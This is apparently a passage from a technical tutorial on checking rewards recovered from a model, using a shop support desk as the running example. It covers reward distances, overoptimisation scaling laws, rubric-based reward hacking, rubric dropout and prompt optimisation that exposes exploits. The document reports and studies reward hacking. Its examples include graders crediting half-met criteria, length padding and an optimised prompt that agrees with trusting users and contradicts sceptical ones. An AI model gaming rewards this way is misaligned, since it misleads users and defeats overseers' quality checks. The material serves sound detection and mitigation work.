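If the developer knew the true reward, they could measure how far the recovered one is from it. Subtracting one set of scores from the other would be misleading, because doubling every score would create a large difference without changing which reply is best, and the difference between a reward with tiny scores and its exact opposite would be small.

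Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, propose a distance called EPIC that ignores differences in shift, positive scale and potential-based shaping. For whole replies to one question, it amounts to subtracting the average score from each reward, computing the correlation ρ between the two, and taking

D = √( (1 − ρ) / 2 )

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. If the log-ratio reward for the kettle replies were the true one, the version with doubled scores would be at distance 0 from it. The reward from the uniform reference would be at 0.03. The reward from the courteous reference reverses the ranking and would be at 0.99.

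Gleave and colleagues prove a limit on how much an agent loses by pursuing the wrong reward. The limit is proportional to the distance between that reward and the right one, and to a factor K, which measures how many times more often some outcome occurs under the optimised agent than in the comparison sample. K can be enormous for text. Reply D, which repeats a heading forty times, had a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ without the prompt. If the comparison sample is the unprompted model's replies and training makes the model write Reply D every time, K is 10⁴⁰ and the limit is too large to be useful.

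Skalse and colleagues propose STARC, a family of distances that are specific to one environment and ignore differences that average out over its random outcomes. But these distances give both an upper and a lower limit on the worst-case loss, so a large distance proves that some harm is possible. Skalse and colleagues show that EPIC gives neither limit under their definition of loss, which covers all pairs of policies and not only the optimal ones. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) raises a more practical problem. EPIC evaluates a learned reward on combinations of situations that were absent from the reward's training data, where its values are inaccurate.

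The shop does not know its true reward, so it can use these distances only in a test where it recovers a known reward from a model trained on that reward, as Joselowitz and colleagues did for toxicity. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *IR³* with five existing reward models, using correlations instead of EPIC or STARC. Their recovered rewards agreed with the known ones on 84% to 88% of pairs. The top tenth of responses under the recovered reward and the top tenth under the known reward overlapped by 89% to 93%, which matters more because training pushes a model towards the top scores.

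A rehearsal tests the method, not the shop's own reward. Its demonstrator also pursues a reward exactly as the method assumes, whereas the shop's agents make mistakes. When the true reward is unknown, Gleave and colleagues suggest measuring the distances between rewards inferred by different methods and trusting the largest cluster. But if every method learned from the same samples, the inferred rewards may all favor initials.

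### Training a fresh model on the reward

The most direct test is to train the unprompted model on the reward and read its replies. Gleave and colleagues warn that a good reward can fail this test because the training went badly, or a bad one can pass because its faults don't show in the test environment.

Suppose the shop prefers refunds to replacements and replacements to store credit, but the recovered reward puts store credit second. The trained model offers refunds and passes the test. Then the shop suspends refunds, and the model offers store credit, the shop's last choice. To catch such faults, the developer should also test the model in situations that the demonstrations did not cover.

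Beigi and colleagues trained new models on their recovered rewards. In one comparison, the new model scored 4.41 under the known reward, while the target model it was meant to reproduce scored 4.55 and the untrained model scored 2.15. GPT-4 preferred its responses to the target's 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the two were equally good. However, two models can earn almost the same reward and still write noticeably different text. The KL divergence from the target fell only from 0.046 to 0.024, so by that measure slightly more than half the difference in behaviour remained.

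### Judging a reward by how it ranks policies

Training a model on every candidate reward takes a lot of compute. In *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, Wang, Ou and colleagues instead check whether a reward ranks a series of policies correctly. The series starts with a policy that imitates the rejected behaviour and moves step by step towards the expert's. They prove that each policy is better than the one before if the steps are exact. They then score samples from each policy with the candidate reward and measure the rank correlation between the order of the scores and the order of the policies.

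For the support desk, the developer could use five models, ranging from the unprompted model to one fully trained to imitate the agents. If the reward ranks them correctly except for swapping the last two, the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 2 / (5 × 24) = 0.9. The swap matters more than this high correlation suggests because it puts the two best models in the wrong order.

The log-ratio reward always passes this test if the series consists of mixtures of the unprompted and prompted models, because its average rises as the mixture shifts toward the prompted model. The test also assumes that the agents' behaviour is optimal. Wang and colleagues tried the method only on grid worlds and simulated control tasks. The series ends at the expert, so it doesn't show what happens when a model goes further.

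### Why a reward that fits can fail in training

The demonstrations and the model's early replies cover a small part of what the model could write. The reward's scores for everything else are extrapolations, and some will be too high. Training favors high-scoring replies, so it can move the model beyond those examples and toward replies that are scored too high. For example, when Wiliński and colleagues froze PARED's discriminator, the model's responses grew to almost three times the length of the demonstrations.

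Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect, which they call overoptimisation. A reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human judges, and they called its score the gold reward. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from its choices. Gao and colleagues then optimised a language model against the smaller ones and tracked the gold reward, which rose at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the curves were

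best-of-N selection: gold reward = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d (α − β log d)

Here α is the initial rate of improvement and β, which is unrelated to the KL penalty, controls how soon quality starts to fall. Best-of-N selection has a KL divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. The first formula peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If quality peaked at 16 samples, the gain would be gone at about 4,200. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

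Noise alone would not make true quality fall. Suppose a learned score is the true quality plus independent noise of equal variance, both normally distributed. Selecting for a higher score then improves quality by half as much as the score, on average, and more selection never makes the expected quality worse. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to text outside the reward model's training data.

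Their gold reward was itself a model, so the experiment leaves out any gap between what judges choose and what people really want. Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula fits these methods too. In that study, correcting for length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

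More data allows more optimisation, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that

gain ≤ σ √( 2 min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

where σ is the spread of the true reward, K is now the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given question. With 20 comparisons and p at its maximum of 1, the logarithm is 3.7, which is the KL divergence of choosing the best of about 110 replies. Past that point, this bound allows no further gain.

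They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For the smallest proxy, with 0.6 billion parameters, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold reward, while the square root of M explained only 80.3%. Log M explained 99.0%, so the results are stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. Since log M roughly doubled over this range, 500 times as much data would justify only about twice the KL divergence.

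### When the model learns to please the rubric

A model can overoptimise a rubric even when the rubric is readable. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, each with its own list of criteria. A weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, checked which criteria a response met in some runs, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, did so in others. Three frontier models independently graded the same responses, but training did not use their grades.

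Every 25 steps, the researchers measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by the grader that all three independent judges rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The graders made the same kinds of mistakes. They marked a two-part criterion as met when the response satisfied only half of it, gave credit for things the response only implied, or accepted text on roughly the right topic. A support-desk grader might likewise accept "see our returns page" for a criterion that requires the return period.

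Better grading did not solve a second problem, which is that training can improve answers by the rubric's criteria while making them worse in other ways. On medical questions, the three judges preferred the model trained with the strong grader on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

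The likely reason is that 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. It is easier to list what a good answer contains than every way it could go wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is only correlational. Still, a shop whose rubric rewards courtesy, a policy citation and safety advice should probably add penalties for false statements and irrelevant text.

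*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tries to make rubrics harder to exploit by leaving out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. All 16 responses to a question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores are comparable. A stock phrase that satisfies only one criterion earns nothing when that criterion is left out. GPT-4o-mini graded the responses during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the models on separate benchmarks every 20 steps. The table gives Claude's scores as percentages. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

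| Qwen3 model and subject | Best, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% dropout | Late, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medical | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medical | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it, and at 60% it did slightly worse than no dropout. In every row, training without dropout and stopping at the best point would have beaten continuing to train with dropout. Finding that point takes a judge that costs about 20 times as much as the training grader, so dropout is most useful when nobody can run the judge often enough.

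Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria both cover courtesy and each is independently dropped half the time, both are missing only a quarter of the time. Dropping similar criteria together improved the results further. The method always keeps at least three criteria, so it would have no effect for a shop whose rubric has only three.

### Reading what a reward favours

Before training on the reward, the developer can search for a prompt that scores well on it and read that prompt. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) does this with GEPA, a method that uses two language models. One performs the task with a system prompt, and the other reads its attempts and their rewards and suggests a better prompt. After many rounds, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average reward on validation questions. The weights never change, so any new strategy must come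 from the prompt.

The study used three deliberately flawed rewards. One favoured agreeing with trusting users' dubious ideas and contradicting sceptical users. The winning prompt described the whole scheme, including how to tell from a user's history whether they were trusting or sceptical. Models trained on the same reward by reinforcement learning very rarely mentioned this distinction in their reasoning. Removing the exploitative instructions from the optimised prompts reduced reward hacking and generally improved performance on the real task.

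The shop recovered its reward from a prompt, and this test turns the reward back into a prompt that the manager can compare with the original. If the new prompt tells the model to sign off with initials, the manager can see at once that the reward is flawed. The developer can make the search more thorough by asking the optimiser to look for exploits, or by showing it high-scoring replies from a model already trained on the reward.

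A harmless prompt doesn't prove that the reward is safe. In two of the three settings, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did, so training can find strategies that the prompt search misses. The prompt may also leave out a habit that the model already has. For example, a model that is already wordy can exploit a bias towards length without any instruction.

After training, the developer can look for the objective that the model actually learned. IR³, a method from Beigi and colleagues, trains a reward network to pick out the trained model's response from a set that also contains four responses from the original model. With enough data, this recovers the log-ratio of the probabilities that the two models assign to a response. IR³ then divides each of the reward network's scores among features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that expresses another network's internal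 activity as a combination of a few recognisable features. The method flags a feature if it contributes an unusually large amount to the scores of known bad responses.

IR³ flagged 22 features for a model biased towards length, in four groups: elaboration, restatement, needless caveats and padded lists. The flagged part of the score separated exploitative responses from others with an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.79 for a simple rule. In another test, penalising the flagged features cut the gap between the training reward and the true one from 1.86 to 0.41. But IR³ needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of the bad behaviour, so someone must already have noticed the problem.

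### Choosing how hard to optimise

The developer should try best-of-N selection before changing the weights, because they can switch it off. They can sample 64 replies to each question and reuse them to estimate the results for every smaller N. If the learned reward keeps rising with N while the manager's opinion of the chosen replies levels off or drops, N has passed its useful range.

The learned reward at that point is also a rough warning level for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that the learned and gold rewards were related in a similar way under both methods, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward. The KL divergence at the peak is not a similar guide, because reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence for the same improvement.

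It is safer to start with a high KL penalty and lower it in steps, because small changes can have large effects. In the kettle example, halving β from 1 to 0.5 triples the KL divergence, from 0.27 to 0.83. If the penalty is too strong, the replies hardly differ from the original model's, and if it is too weak, they drift in length or repeat stock phrases. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a stronger penalty worked like stopping training earlier and did not improve the gold reward at a given KL divergence, though they suspected that this depended on their settings. The penalty therefore limits the damage from a bad reward but does not correct the reward itself.

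All of this depends on a measure of quality that plays no part in training. The manager could compare replies from the new and old models without seeing the rubric or knowing which model wrote which reply. With 50 pairs, a win rate for the new model between about 36% and 64% is consistent with no change. A language model from another family can check more often. If it keeps giving high ratings to replies that the manager dislikes, it probably shares the reward's biases and the shop needs a different judge.

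When quality stalls, the developer can collect the manager's choices on the model's latest replies and refit the reward. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds β d log k to the final gold reward. Going from one round to four adds 1.4 β d, and going from four to sixteen adds the same amount again. This estimate is calculated from their formula, not measured in an experiment. The gain comes only from covering unfamiliar text, since refitting does not reduce the loss from noise. After each refit, the developer should repeat the ranking and editing tests and check that the new reward still predicts the manager's earlier choices, because refitting can lose something the previous reward had captured.

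The learned reward does not show when to stop training. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak grader, it was highest at or near the last checkpoint, long after the independent judges' scores had peaked. They found a better signal in the model's own probabilities. They sampled responses from the current model with the rubric in its context, then measured how much less likely the same model found those responses without the rubric. This gap narrows as the model learns to respond without the rubric as it would with it. Over the course of training, the gap correlated with the independent judges' scores at 0.91 to 0.97, and it reached its best value within 100 steps of their peak.

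The support desk could try the same measurement with the manager's original prompt instead of the rubric. If the gap stops narrowing, or the manager's comparisons stop improving for several checks in a row, the developer should end the run and go back to the best checkpoint.
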